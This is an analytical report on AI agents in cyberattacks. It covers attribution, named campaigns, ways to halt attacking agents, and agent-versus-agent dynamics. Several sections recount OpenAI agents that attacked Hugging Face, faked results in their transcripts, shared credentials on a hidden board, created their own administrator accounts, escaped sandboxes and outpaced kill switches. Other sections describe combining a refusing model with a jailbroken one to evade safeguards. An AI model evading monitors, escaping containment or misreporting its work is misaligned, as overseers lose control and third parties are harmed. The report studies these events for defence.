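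Agents also make revealing mistakes. This operator was fairly careful, emptying folders after use and limiting what one coding tool stored. But when the operator sent the agent a command over the messaging service Telegram, the agent made the operator's entire home folder public. Unit 42 found access keys, target lists, command history and logs of the agent's sessions there. It notes that some of this evidence would not have existed if the operator had worked by hand. Unit 42 places the operator in Zhuhai, China, citing their activity on the code-sharing site GitHub. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* describes Unit 42's assessment as one of moderate confidence.

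The most important new source of evidence is the AI provider, whose records can include the account, payment details, prompts and the addresses used to log in. These records can contain personal details that a victim's logs are unlikely to contain. For example, Anthropic reported that two members of the Changsha group were undergraduates in computer engineering, and that one was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at a security company.

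But provider records can be misleading. The French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen access keys, switching between them so that the requests blended in with the owners' own. Other operators go through resellers or through a proxy service, as knaithe did with two American coding tools.

Investigators may not even know which model an attacker's agent used. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* reports that two Chinese AI companies, Moonshot and DeepSeek, silently forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as their own. An investigator who finds calls to DeepSeek in a harness therefore can't be certain that a DeepSeek model chose the actions.

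### Adding up the clues

A worked example shows how much these changes matter. All of its numbers are invented for illustration. Investigators suspect a particular group and start with even odds, 1 to 1, that it was responsible. They then estimate a likelihood ratio for each clue. This is the probability of finding the clue if the group is responsible, divided by the probability of finding it if someone else is. Suppose that half of the group's attacks follow the office hours of a certain city, while only 5 percent of other attackers' do. The ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.05 = 10. Suppose also that the language of the code has a ratio of 10. If the two clues are independent, the investigators can multiply the ratios:

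1 × 10 × 10 = 100

The odds are now 100 to 1 that the group did it, or about 99 percent.

If the attacker is an agent that runs day and night, activity at any hour is equally likely whoever is responsible, so the ratio for working hours drops to 1. The ratio for language might be 2. The odds are then 1 × 1 × 2, or 2 to 1, which is about 67 percent. Suppose a provider then reports that the account's owner paid with a card the suspected group has used before, and the investigators give this record a ratio of 50. The odds return to 100 to 1. The investigators are as sure as they were with the human hacker, but nearly all of their certainty now depends on one company's record.

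The result also depends on the starting odds. If twenty groups were equally likely at the outset, the odds for any one of them would be 1 to 19, and the same evidence would raise them only to about 5 to 1. Prejudice can distort the starting odds. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi investigators who discover that local Shia activists attacked the national oil company and assume, without enough evidence, that Iran ordered the attack.

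If the operator runs an open-weight model on their own machines, no provider has a record, and the odds stay at 2 to 1 until investigators find other evidence. They might seize the server and discover that the agent's instructions mention the group's earlier victims. If they gave that evidence a likelihood ratio of 5, the odds would rise to 10 to 1.

False flags can hurt attribution more than the missing record does. Rid and Buchanan consider both working hours and language easy to fake. In the human hacker example, if one in five other attackers imitated the suspected group and always left the language clue, and the rest still left it by chance 5 percent of the time, the clue would appear in 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 24 percent of other attackers' operations. Its ratio would fall from 10 to about 2.

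Adding the clue from working hours doesn't help, because an imitator would fake both the language and the hours, so the two clues would no longer be independent. They would appear together in 25 percent of the group's own attacks (0.5 × 0.5) and in about 20 percent of everyone else's. Their combined ratio would be roughly 1.2, instead of the 100 the investigators had assumed. Agents make such imitation easy, since an operator can tell an agent which language to write in and when to work.

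An account record is harder to fake, but an attacker with a stolen key can still implicate the account's owner. Suppose the payment record would turn up in half of the group's own attacks and 1 percent of other people's, which gives the ratio of 50. If one in ten other attackers could work through an account that implicates the group, the ratio would fall below 5 and the final odds to about 9 to 1. Logs from a seized server can also be forged, as the faked results in some of the OpenAI agents' transcripts show.

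### Campaigns that a provider discovered

In August 2025 Anthropic (2025) reported that a cybercriminal had used Claude Code to steal data from organisations in several countries and extort money from them, an operation it tracks as GTG-2002. OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat* reports at least 17 victims within one month, including healthcare organisations, emergency services and government bodies. The attacker kept standing instructions for the agent in a configuration file, and Claude analysed victims' finances to help set the ransoms, which sometimes exceeded $500,000, according to Briefly's *Anthropic Disrupts AI-Powered Cyberattacks Automating Theft and Extortion Across Critical Sectors*.

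Anthropic has described the agent's autonomy in this case in two ways. Jacob Klein, who leads its threat intelligence team, said in 2025 that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end". A few months later, Anthropic wrote that people had still been very much in the loop and directing the work. Both statements can be true if Claude took part in every stage while people directed it.

Accounts also differ on how many people were behind the attack. *Cybercriminals Exploit Anthropic’s AI in Global Extortion Campaign* (Constantinescu, 2025) attributes it to a gang, while Klein cited it as an example of one person doing what used to take a team. Rid and Buchanan could treat attacks on many targets as a possible sign of a large organisation with a division of labour, but that inference no longer works when one person can run many agents.

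The Chinese espionage campaign of September 2025, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002, hit targets including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. It relied mostly on open-source security tools, which gave few clues to the attacker's identity. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group but didn't publish the technical evidence. The Express Tribune reports that several analysts objected, because other security companies need such details to check whether the same activity appears in their own data. Rid and Buchanan argue that publishing more detail makes an attribution more credible and helps others to improve it. Anthropic could see the accounts and prompts, so it may well have had good grounds for its attribution, but outsiders cannot check them.

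Outside experts also doubted Anthropic's estimate that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work. The company based it on the volume, speed and pattern of requests, with activity at times reaching several operations per second. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa of the University of St. Gallen points out that Claude made errors people had to correct and suggests that existing tools and scripts could have been about as efficient. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University finds much of the account plausible but probably overstated. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia University and NYU, considers the attacks trivial but thinks it significant that the AI largely coordinated them.

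The disagreement is partly about what to count. An agent can carry out 90% of the operations while people make all the decisions that determine the outcome. Speed alone is weak evidence of autonomy, because an ordinary script can send several requests a second. However, Anthropic could read what Claude was doing, an advantage the sceptics lacked. For attribution, the exact percentage matters less than the decisions people still make, because a person may leave a trace each time they make one.

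### Campaigns found through the attackers' own files

In November 2026 Google reported an operation in which people did not make even those decisions. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a system of several agents that its researchers named exploit_agent. As Otto explains, the system monitored security updates to widely used software, worked out which flaws they fixed and automatically exploited them. It used both commercial models and models running on the attackers' own machines. Google believes this was the first intrusion that AI carried out with no person involved at any stage. Stolen data on one of the attackers' servers indicated that the targets were French websites in media, entertainment and education.

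The main clue to the operators was Russian-language comments in the code. One configuration file included a comment with an instruction to enter access keys there and not in a chat. That sounds like advice from an AI coding assistant, and if it was, the comment may be in Russian only because someone requested the code in Russian. That would still suggest a Russian-speaking operator, but Russian speakers live in many countries, and anyone can ask a model for Russian comments. Google described the hackers as Russian-speaking and did not name a group or a state, and such evidence can support little more than that.

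The security company TrendAI had more evidence but still could not name the attackers. It examined three servers that attackers had left exposed, along with their tools, target lists, logs and command histories. On one server, the CyberStrikeAI harness had divided an attack among 44 agents. In a short period in October 2026, the agents tested for weaknesses at no fewer than 19 organisations, at least 16 of them in Japan. The harness automated every step from scouting to stealing data and writing reports. The Hacker News reports that TrendAI does not know which models the attackers used and has no evidence that the three cases share an operator.

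Researchers who examined the exposed servers learned more about the operator where AI had done less of the work. CyberStrikeAI had produced a report in the same format for every target, with an index of evidence, and TrendAI noted that these came from the platform rather than an operator. On another server, AI had only helped to develop tools and scripts. There the researchers could describe an experienced operator who had run at least six campaigns since January and had established ways of automating work and managing evidence.

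In 2026 the security company Acronis uncovered BOSSAI, a group of 12 AI agents that a single operator ran from Taiwan. In its report, *BOSSAI*, Acronis counts hundreds of targets, including banks, universities and emergency services, in eleven countries, and confirms thefts of medical and personal data. The agents had a great deal of autonomy and were told not to bother the operator, so they decided on their own to pass over a Honduran military base that they judged to be outside their task. Although Acronis could examine the operator's whole working environment, it says the operator's affiliation is unclear, as are any goals beyond compromising as many organisations as possible, presumably for money.

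This operator started with models whose use a provider could see. Commercial models helped build the infrastructure but repeatedly refused to carry out attacks, and Chinese open-weight models refused too. The operator then turned to locally run models altered to remove their refusals. These were less capable and made many mistakes, and the agents sometimes produced more data than one person could handle.

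### Do agents make attribution impossible?

Some of these cases support the view that AI agents make attacks harder to trace. TrendAI had an attacker's logs and command history but could not identify them, and Google had the code of exploit_agent but learned little more than a language from it. Investigators can no longer tell states from amateurs by skill, attackers share the same public tools, and stolen keys implicate innocent companies. In the worked example, the use of an agent on an open-weight model reduced near certainty to odds of 2 to 1, and a competent false flag could remove even that advantage.

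Others argue that agents leave more evidence than people do. According to Otto, Google found that systems like exploit_agent give up stealth for speed and leave conspicuous traces. Agents also keep notes and logs to continue their work, and operators don't always protect these files. VULONE's *China-Linked Hackers Targeted Governments Across Asia. We Hacked Their Infrastructure* describes another exposed server, which one operator used to run 66 AI-driven operations in sixteen days. In knaithe's case, the agent itself published the evidence.

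These examples show that investigators can sometimes trace agents, so the claim that tracing is impossible is wrong. But they are a poor guide to how often tracing succeeds, because the sample is biased. TrendAI, Unit 42 and VULONE could study attackers who had left their servers open, and Anthropic could catch those who used Claude. Operators who avoided both mistakes would not appear in any of these reports, and nobody knows how many there are.

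More records also help with some questions of attribution more than others. Logs and harness files are good evidence of what an agent did, on which machine and usually with which model. They may lead to an operator's alias or city, as they did with knaithe. They seldom identify a sponsor, unless the operator wrote down who they were working for. Anthropic linked the Russian group to Midnight Blizzard, a long-established espionage group, through older kinds of evidence: an operator's language and alias, the group's methods and targets, and earlier public reporting. A government that wants to hold another state legally responsible must meet further tests.

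Operators can hide best if they run open-weight models on their own machines and keep those machines closed to outsiders. BOSSAI's operator had to accept weaker models, however, and attackers who try commercial models first may leave a trail before they give up on them. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safety systems had refused requests from an account it believes was connected to knaithe's campaign, and that it had disabled the account before Unit 42 shared its findings. As open-weight models improve, fewer attackers will need to risk leaving a trail by trying commercial ones.

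## Who can stop an attacking agent, and how?

An operator who moves to an open-weight model to avoid leaving a trail also makes the agent harder to stop, because no model provider can cut it off. But the agent still needs a computer to run on, a network connection and credentials for the systems it attacks, and someone usually has to pay for the computer. Whoever supplies one of these things can take it away. Whether that ends the attack depends mostly on how soon the supplier notices and whether the agent has a replacement.

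### Levers on people and on agents

Police can arrest human hackers. Governments can threaten them, pay them to change sides or order their own hackers to stop. Hackers also get tired and run out of material. Just Security cites an analysis by Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, who found that Russian cyber operations in Ukraine became much cruder within weeks of the invasion, once the operators had used up their initial technical resources.

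None of this works directly on an agent, which can't be imprisoned and doesn't tire, but it can work on the operator if someone can find them. An agent on a rented server could carry on after its operator's arrest until the rental ended or someone switched it off. The table compares the ways to stop an agent. The speeds are rough and assume that whoever can stop the agent has already found it and is willing to act.

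| Lever | Who holds it | Speed | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrest, threats or payment | Police and governments | Months or years | Nobody knows the operator, or a state protects them |
| The agent's off switch | Operator | Seconds | The operator refuses, hasn't noticed the attack or has lost contact |
| Model access | Provider | Minutes | The agent has another account or an open-weight model |
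| Computing power | Hosting company or owner of the hardware | Minutes, or weeks if it takes a court order | Copies run elsewhere, or on stolen computing power |
| Credentials | Victim and whoever issued them | Minutes | The agent holds others, or has created its own accounts |
| Network connections | Victim, hosting company, internet providers | Minutes in one network, days across borders | The agent has another route or needs no orders |
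| Money | Banks, card companies, cryptocurrency exchanges | Days | The agent steals what it needs |

A model provider can block an account in moments, but finding every account an attacker uses takes longer. Anthropic spent ten days finding the accounts behind the 2025 espionage campaign. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published a report on highly autonomous attack agents in March 2026, and Just Security's article summarises it. IAPS expects skilled operators to run their own models so that no provider can cut them off. These operators might still need a provider if open-weight models aren't good enough, if they need a stronger model for a few hard steps, or if they can't yet afford their own hardware.

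Computing power is harder to replace than an account. The IAPS report proposes that a cloud company could suspend an account or slow its chips on early signs of trouble, but cut the power to a site only with strong evidence of a major danger, since other customers depend on it. An agent skilled at hacking can't easily sabotage a physical switch. Cloud companies could also check more carefully who is buying.

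Attackers who use stolen computing power avoid most of these measures. In the ransomware case that Unit 42 investigated, the attacker used the victim's own cloud AI service, so the people best placed to cut off the agents didn't know about them. If an attacker's software is on many victims' machines, a court can authorise a clean-up. The US Justice Department has used a warrant to remove malicious software from hundreds of computers in the United States, but it would need other governments' help to do the same abroad.

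Cancelling a stolen credential is quick and inconveniences only its rightful owner, but it is hard to know which credentials the agent holds. OpenAI's agents shared Hugging Face credentials on a message board that the company could not see, and created their own administrator accounts on OpenAI's systems.

Cutting an agent's network connection may also fail, because the agent can find another. OpenAI's agents found a new route to the internet within about a day of the company restarting its evaluations in July. Disconnection also does little against software that can run without outside instructions. Just Security describes "agentic implants", small models or harnesses that attackers install on a compromised machine to make decisions there, and reports that Google has already seen early versions.

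Cutting off an agent's funding is a slow way to stop it, and an agent that can steal may not need a sponsor's money. North Korean hackers stole more than $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, according to the analytics company Elliptic. The IAPS report suggests that agents could fund themselves in the same way. It proposes that exchanges and banks require agents to be registered before making large payments, but predicts that the smaller decentralised platforms will evade such rules.

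All of these methods work less well against an agent that has copied itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that defenders have a 95 percent chance of finding and stopping each copy, and that finding one doesn't help them find the next. Their chance of stopping all of ten copies is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent. For a hundred copies it is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 percent. The true odds are probably better, because real copies tend to hide in similar places and behave in similar ways. But a single surviving copy can start new ones, whereas a gang member left alone after the others are arrested has to do all the work.

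### How much happens before a halt

OpenAI has published its target response times, so one can estimate how much an agent would do before the company stopped it. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a target of 30 minutes for raising an alert after monitoring detects worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and must pause the activity if they can't. An hour may therefore pass between detection and the order to pause.

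The halt itself is much faster. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, allows at most 35 seconds between the order and the end of the model's output. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the central system that carries out the halt. The system is connected to every research job that runs a model, and if it breaks down, those jobs' output stops too.

Hugging Face recovered 17,613 of the intruders' actions over about 108 hours, which is some 163 an hour. On the busiest day, 11 July, it recovered 7,677, or about 320 an hour. At those rates, the agents would have taken this many actions during each delay:

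| Delay | At the average pace | At the busiest day's pace |
|---|---|---|
| 35 seconds (the halt) | 1.6 | 3 |
| 30 minutes (the alert, or the staff's check) | 82 | 160 |
| 1 hour (both) | 163 | 320 |
| 5.5 hours (from alert to first halted runs on 19 July) | 900 | 1,760 |

The halt accounts for only about 1 percent of the delay. Making it instantaneous would prevent three actions on the busiest day, while cutting the time staff have from 30 minutes to 15 would prevent 80.

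The number of actions is a crude measure of harm, and most of these actions failed. The agents took almost 13 hours to go from their first foothold on Hugging Face's servers to administrator-level access, so halting them after one hour would probably have prevented most of the damage. OpenAI's main problem in July was that the alert came six days after the attack had ended. Agents can also work much faster than these averages. In the 2025 espionage campaign, requests at times reached several per second. Even at two per second, an agent would take 70 actions in 35 seconds and 7,200 in an hour.

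Stopping an agent automatically, without waiting for a person, removes most of the delay. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, OpenAI now automatically stops a training job if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. Automatic stops suit actions that an agent should never take, but most warning signs are more ambiguous, and each false alarm interrupts legitimate work. OpenAI says the security work after the Hugging Face attack brought "great cost and delays", and estimates that monitoring alone uses about 20 percent as much computing as the work being monitored.

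A halt system can also fail when someone needs it. On 20 September 2026, a month after OpenAI had announced tighter controls, an agent that was supposed to have no internet access found a gap in the network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot (Kahn, *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, 2026). The company's kill switch also failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI then stopped running its most capable models until 1 October. Stopping everything is crude, but it doesn't require knowing which agent is misbehaving. Only the models' owner can do it, and the owner bears the cost.

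### Are agents easier to control than people?

A company that runs an agent can more or less switch it off, read its thoughts and retrain its character, none of which an employer can do to a member of staff. This is the best reason to think that agents are easier to control than employees.

A large share of the agents attacking Hugging Face stopped at the same moment, which criminal gangs don't do. But OpenAI later took ten days to find every version of the models behind the attack, even though it owned them all.

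By inspecting the transcripts, the outside reviewers could read the agents' own reasoning, which is far more than detectives learn about human suspects. But some transcripts contained faked results, and the reviewers relied heavily on AI, including a model that had taken part in the attack, to read them. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* reports that Greenblatt half-jokingly called the exercise a "slop-vestigation".

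Retraining appears to have worked at least once. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that failed during limited internal use, in new ways that earlier tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and worked to make the model follow its developers' intentions more closely. The company published this account on 20 July, the same day its responders linked its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face. Developers can only train away failures they know about, and training had also rewarded some of the behaviour behind that attack.

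Cotra doubts that confinement can make up for this. She told Axios that hardening sandboxes alone is a "losing battle", because agents will be much more capable in six months and will look for holes as long as they have the same motivations. The September escape at OpenAI supports her view, although a single escape doesn't show that every sandbox will fail. She proposes developing training that doesn't leave models motivated to cheat, and setting minimum standards for every company.

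Those who think agents are harder to control than people can point out that agents are fast, numerous and easy to restart. Agents may also be less likely to betray one another. Human conspiracies often fail because someone quarrels with the others, boasts or goes to the police. None of the agents that attacked Hugging Face alerted a human, although a few considered it. Other agents might behave differently, because this was a single incident involving models trained to work together.

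Specifying who operates the agent resolves much of the disagreement. A company that wants to stop its agents has powers over them that no employer has over people. OpenAI had difficulty in July because it did not notice the attack and did not know where all the copies were. A hostile operator can use the same powers to make an agent attack more reliably, as BOSSAI's operator did by switching to altered models that would not refuse. Against a hostile operator, outsiders have only the measures in the table, and the most precise of these, restricting model access, is the first they lose.

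### Programs that outran their makers

Attackers lost control of their software long before it contained AI models. On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a worm that infected thousands of computers within 24 hours, roughly a tenth of those on the internet. He had meant it to spread unobtrusively. The worm checked whether a machine already had a copy, but one time in seven it installed itself regardless, in case administrators had faked the result. Copies piled up until the machines became unusable. Morris and a friend sent an anonymous message explaining how to stop the worm, but the network was so congested that the message arrived too late.

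In 2017, Russian military hackers released the NotPetya malware through an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It spread by itself from Ukraine to companies around the world, including the shipping firm Maersk, and made their data unrecoverable. The US government put the total damage at about $10 billion. NotPetya's makers had no remote switch to stop it.

Neither worm needed a model or a provider, so nobody could stop it by closing an account, but neither worm could change its methods. A provider could stop an agent that depends on its commercial model by closing the agent's account. If an agent ran its own model on stolen computers, no provider could do this, and the agent could also adapt when defenders blocked it.

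### Highly autonomous cyber-capable agents

The IAPS report covers this more independent kind of agent. It defines a highly autonomous cyber-capable agent as a system that can run a whole campaign without human supervision, at a level equivalent to at least ten experienced hackers working for several months with up to $1 million. Such an agent must be good at breaking into well-defended networks and at keeping itself going, which includes setting up servers, coordinating its copies, finding money and computing power, avoiding shutdown and improving its own methods. The exploit_agent system that Google reported in November 2026 worked without people, but it attacked websites through newly fixed flaws, which is well short of a months-long campaign inside a defended network.

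The report gives an example of each way an operator might lose control. An agent built to disrupt a foreign military network could drift from its goal, spread into civilian systems and shut down hospitals. An enemy could seize the channel that carries an agent's orders and turn the agent on its owner. Or several agents, each working as designed, could attack overlapping networks and together cause outages nobody intended. Just Security adds that the most useful attack agents would also be the hardest to switch off, because an agent built to survive an enemy's defences has the skills to survive its operator's attempts to stop it.

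A fail-safe for an attacking agent is very difficult to design. It has to work for the operator but not for anyone else, and the agent may have no contact with its operator because regular messages would reveal the agent. A simple instruction to stop on command is not enough, since the agent is also meant to resist shutdown.

The report therefore proposes adding a second agent to monitor the first. The monitor would check the main agent's behaviour and memory for signs of tampering, and could destroy the system if it found them. It would run on a separate model with few tools, so that an enemy would have to compromise both agents. It would be designed to err on the side of shutting the system down, even though some missions would fail as a result. But an enemy who knew which signs the monitor responds to might be able to trigger a shutdown deliberately.

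The other proposal is a hidden trigger that only the operator knows. The operator would have to send it to the agent without revealing who sent it, and remove any mention of it from the training data so that the agent couldn't learn to recognise and disable it. The report says that many of these safeguards are immature or untested, and concludes that using such agents for high-risk operations without adequate safeguards would probably be unjustifiable. A government that sees a rival deploying such agents may not wait for adequate safeguards.

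### When such agents might arrive

The report offers 2028 to 2030 as a reasonable guess, and calls its own calculation naive. The calculation uses time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, had a horizon of 6 hours 34 minutes on software tasks. The report set the threshold at a month of work, or about 192 hours, and assumed that horizons double every seven months:

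192 ÷ 6.57 ≈ 29, which is about 4.9 doublings

4.9 × 7 months ≈ 34 months after December 2025, or late 2028

For hacking tasks, it used the UK AI Security Institute's measured horizon of 1 hour 20 minutes in mid-2025 and a doubling time of eight months. The projection requires about 7.2 doublings, which gives a date of spring 2030.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks now double faster, about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the 4.9 doublings take about 18 months instead of 34, and the software estimate moves from late 2028 to mid-2027. If hacking skills improved equally fast, the second estimate would move from 2030 to late summer 2027, but METR's figure doesn't show that they do.

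Starting from the latest measurement gives a slightly later date, September 2027. Kinniment and colleagues found horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. Going from 27 to 192 hours takes about 2.8 doublings, or ten months from November 2026.

All these dates are for succeeding half the time, which may not be enough in a break-in, where one conspicuous mistake can end the whole operation. GPT-5.2's horizon for succeeding 80 percent of the time was only 55 minutes. Going from there to 192 hours takes about 7.7 doublings, which at the new pace means spring 2028. But attackers can easily retry many steps, and for those even a low success rate may be enough. The tests also don't measure some of the skills the definition requires, such as staying hidden for months, and the date will depend on whichever of these takes longest to develop. The faster doubling time is still a good reason to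 treat 2028 as a late estimate for the software skills involved, but it is much weaker evidence about the other skills.

### Self-replication and last resorts

Agents would become much harder to stop if they could copy themselves onto machines that nobody had given them. A harness is ordinary software and easy to copy, but a copy that still calls a commercial model stops working when the provider blocks it. To be independent of the provider, the agent needs its own copy of a model. It could download an open-weight model, but it would have to steal a closed one from the company that guards it. Either way, a capable model needs powerful chips, which most hacked computers don't have.

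The UK AI Security Institute tested models on simplified versions of tasks that self-replication would require, such as passing the identity checks needed to buy computing power. Success rates rose from about 5 percent in 2023 to about 60 percent in 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). The institute did not find that models could carry out the whole sequence undetected in the real world. The field moves fast enough that these results are already old, and current models are probably better. The agents that attacked Hugging Face still depended on OpenAI's models, so OpenAI could eventually shut them down.

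The IAPS report considers it unlikely that the first highly autonomous agents would form a self-sustaining rogue population, because they would have to support themselves, keep to their own goals and withstand several parties trying to stop them. It also warns that the change to self-sustaining agents might be hard to foresee.

Governments would have few good options for stopping an attacking agent. Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND examines some of them in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025). One is to shut down large parts of the internet temporarily by pressing the biggest network companies to stop announcing the routes that other networks use to reach those companies' customers. But these companies operate under many governments, which would all have to agree while the agent was moving to other routes and countries. Hospitals,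 banks and the defenders themselves would also lose their connections.

Vermeer also considers "hunter/killer" AI, which would track down a rogue agent and disable or destroy it without cutting everyone else off. But a hunter would have to enter other people's computers without permission and keep working while a skilled opponent tried to subvert it, so its operators would need the same fail-safes that nobody has yet shown to work.

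## What happens when agents meet other agents on a network?

An agent that breaks into a network may find other agents already working there for a rival attacker, the network's owner or an unrelated business. The agents' operators often know nothing about one another. Each agent reacts to what the others do, which can lead to results that none of the operators wanted.

*When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) describes Moltbook, a social network for agents only, which opened in January 2026 and had more than 1.5 million agent accounts within days. About 17,000 people ran them, an average of nearly 90 each. A misconfigured database then exposed 1.5 million of the agents' login tokens, and anyone who found one could have acted as someone else's agent.

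### Four kinds of encounter

Attackers may compete for the same machine. Removing everyone else who is using a server gives an intruder more of its computing power, and removing careless rivals who might attract attention helps an intruder stay hidden. The exploit_agent system that Google reported in November 2026 removed rivals' access. If a later intruder deletes an earlier one's tools and logs, an investigator may blame the later intruder for data that the earlier one stole.

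An attacking agent may also meet an automated defender, which can lock accounts, isolate machines and repair flaws. The two can respond to each other many times before a person looks at the first alert.

One agent can hijack another by planting text for it to read. Csernatoni and Pawlak give the example of a company's agent that, while collecting information about threats, comes across a web page with instructions to send passwords to an outside server. The attacker doesn't have to break in, because the hijacked agent already has access.

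Agents with different tasks can also cooperate, as OpenAI's did on their message board in July 2026. An operator can arrange this deliberately with models from different developers. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Jones and colleagues combined Claude 3 Opus, then a leading model with strict safeguards, with a weaker Llama 2 model whose safeguards they had broken. Claude did the parts that were difficult but looked harmless, and Llama did the parts that Claude would have refused. Together the models produced deliberately insecure code in 43 percent of attempts, compared with less than 3 percent for either model alone. In a real attack, Claude's provider would see only requests that looked harmless, and no provider would see what the open-weight Llama did.

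### The book that cost $23 million

A harmless case from 2011 shows how two programs can produce a result that neither owner chose. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen (2011) describes how a researcher in his laboratory went to buy a genetics book on Amazon. Two sellers, profnath and bordeebook, were offering new copies, and each used a program that calculated its price from the other's.

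Each rule made sense by itself. Profnath charged 0.9983 times bordeebook's price to stay slightly cheaper. Bordeebook charged 1.270589 times profnath's price. According to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*, Eisen presumed that bordeebook didn't have a copy and would have to buy one elsewhere if a customer ordered it, which would explain the higher price.

Suppose bordeebook's price is P. Profnath's program changes its own price to 0.9983 × P. Bordeebook's program then multiplies that by 1.270589:

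1.270589 × 0.9983 × P ≈ 1.268 × P

Every round therefore raises the price by about 27 percent. A book that starts at $100 costs about $1,080 after ten rounds and more than $23 million after 52. Techdirt's *The Infinite Loop Of Algorithmic Pricing On Amazon* notes that the programs seemed to check prices only once a day, so the climb took weeks. At one round per second, the same climb would have taken less than a minute.

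The book's price peaked on 18 April 2011 at $23,698,655.93, plus $3.99 for shipping. Black Gate's *Why Amazon Lists Books For Over $20 Million* recounts that someone at profnath then noticed and cut its price to $106.23, and bordeebook's program automatically lowered its own to $134.97.

The price exploded because the product of the two multipliers was greater than 1. If bordeebook had used 1.001 instead, the product would have been about 0.9993 and the price would have slowly fallen. Neither seller could have worked out from its own rule alone whether the price would rise or fall, but either could have prevented the explosion by setting a maximum price.

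### From prices to break-ins

Attacking and defending agents can get into a similar loop. For example, a hospital might have 500 networked machines, with an intruder's agent on one of them. The hospital's defensive agent disconnects any machine where it finds the intruder. The intruder's agent has instructions to keep its access, so for every machine it loses, it breaks into two more. If it always succeeds, the defender disconnects one machine, then two, then four. After eight rounds 255 machines are offline, and the ninth round disconnects the rest. The hospital has to close even though both agents followed their instructions. Neither operator wanted this, since the intruder was after patient records and the hospital was trying to keep treating patients.

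As in the pricing loop, each rule is reasonable on its own, each agent reacts to the other's last move, and nobody has set a limit. The length of a round again determines whether people can step in. If each round takes a day, the staff will notice in time, but if each takes a minute, the hospital is offline in nine minutes. The equivalent of a maximum price would be a rule that the defensive agent may not disconnect more than, say, 20 machines without a person's approval.

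The pricing and hospital cases also differ in several ways. The pricing programs used fixed multipliers, so anyone who knew both could have predicted every price. An agent can change its methods during a fight, which makes the outcome of each step much harder to predict. But an agent might notice that something has gone wrong and stop, which the pricing programs could not do. The hospital loop ends when there are no machines left, whereas prices can rise without limit. The prices were also public, so an outsider could spot the problem, while a fight inside a network may be visible only to the agents involved.

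The most important difference is how the loop can end. Profnath stopped the pricing loop by itself, at no cost, and the old price returned within a day or so. A hospital that switches off its defensive agent leaves the intruder inside, and switching the machines back on doesn't undo the harm to patients who went without treatment.

The 2010 "flash crash" is a closer parallel in speed and damage. The US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes while automated trading programs reacted to one another. Hammond and colleagues report that later studies found the programs worsened the crash but did not cause it. Trading stopped temporarily during the crash, and Hammond and colleagues suggest that regulators could require similar automatic pauses wherever agents interact in safety-critical systems. But on a network under attack, only the defender would obey such a rule.

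### Contests between machines

In August 2016, DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the first big hacking contest between fully automated systems. In the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge, seven systems looked for flaws in unfamiliar programs, repaired their own copies and attacked their rivals' copies. A system called Mayhem won. It then competed against human teams at the DEF CON hacking conference and came last. The contest showed that machines could attack and defend without people, but only on a simplified operating system that DARPA had created for it.

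Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, tested language-model agents in 23 matches. In each match, two teams received identical computers with security flaws and had 15 minutes to protect their own and break into the other's. Each team had an attacking agent and a defending agent, all running on Claude Sonnet 4. The defender had the administrator's password for its computer, while the attacker knew only the target's network address. Teams scored points for capturing secret files and for keeping their own services running.

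The 23 matches give 46 results for attackers and 46 for defenders:

| Result | Teams (of 46) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker got into the other team's computer | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defender repaired at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defender also kept all services running | 11 | 23.9% |
| Defender also kept every intruder out | 7 | 15.2% |

Defenders did significantly better than attackers when success meant repairing one flaw, but the difference disappeared when they also had to keep their services running. Of the 25 defenders that repaired something, 14 failed to keep their services fully available. Some defending agents caused this themselves, for example by breaking the remote login settings, which matches the half of the hospital loop in which the defender does the damage.

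Twelve matches ended in draws, usually because neither team captured anything and all services stayed up. Only 3 of the 11 victories came from capturing files. The other eight went to the team whose services had been more available. In one of these, a team won by 143 points to 85 although neither side had captured a file.

Balassone and colleagues present these results as evidence against the view that AI favours attackers, but the evidence is weak. With so few matches, a real advantage for either side could easily have gone undetected. Repairing one flaw and breaking into a computer also differ in difficulty, so the result depends heavily on which successes one compares. Real attackers have more than 15 minutes, and real defenders must protect thousands of machines, often without knowing which ones an attacker will try. Much stronger models have also appeared since Claude Sonnet 4 was released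 in May 2025.

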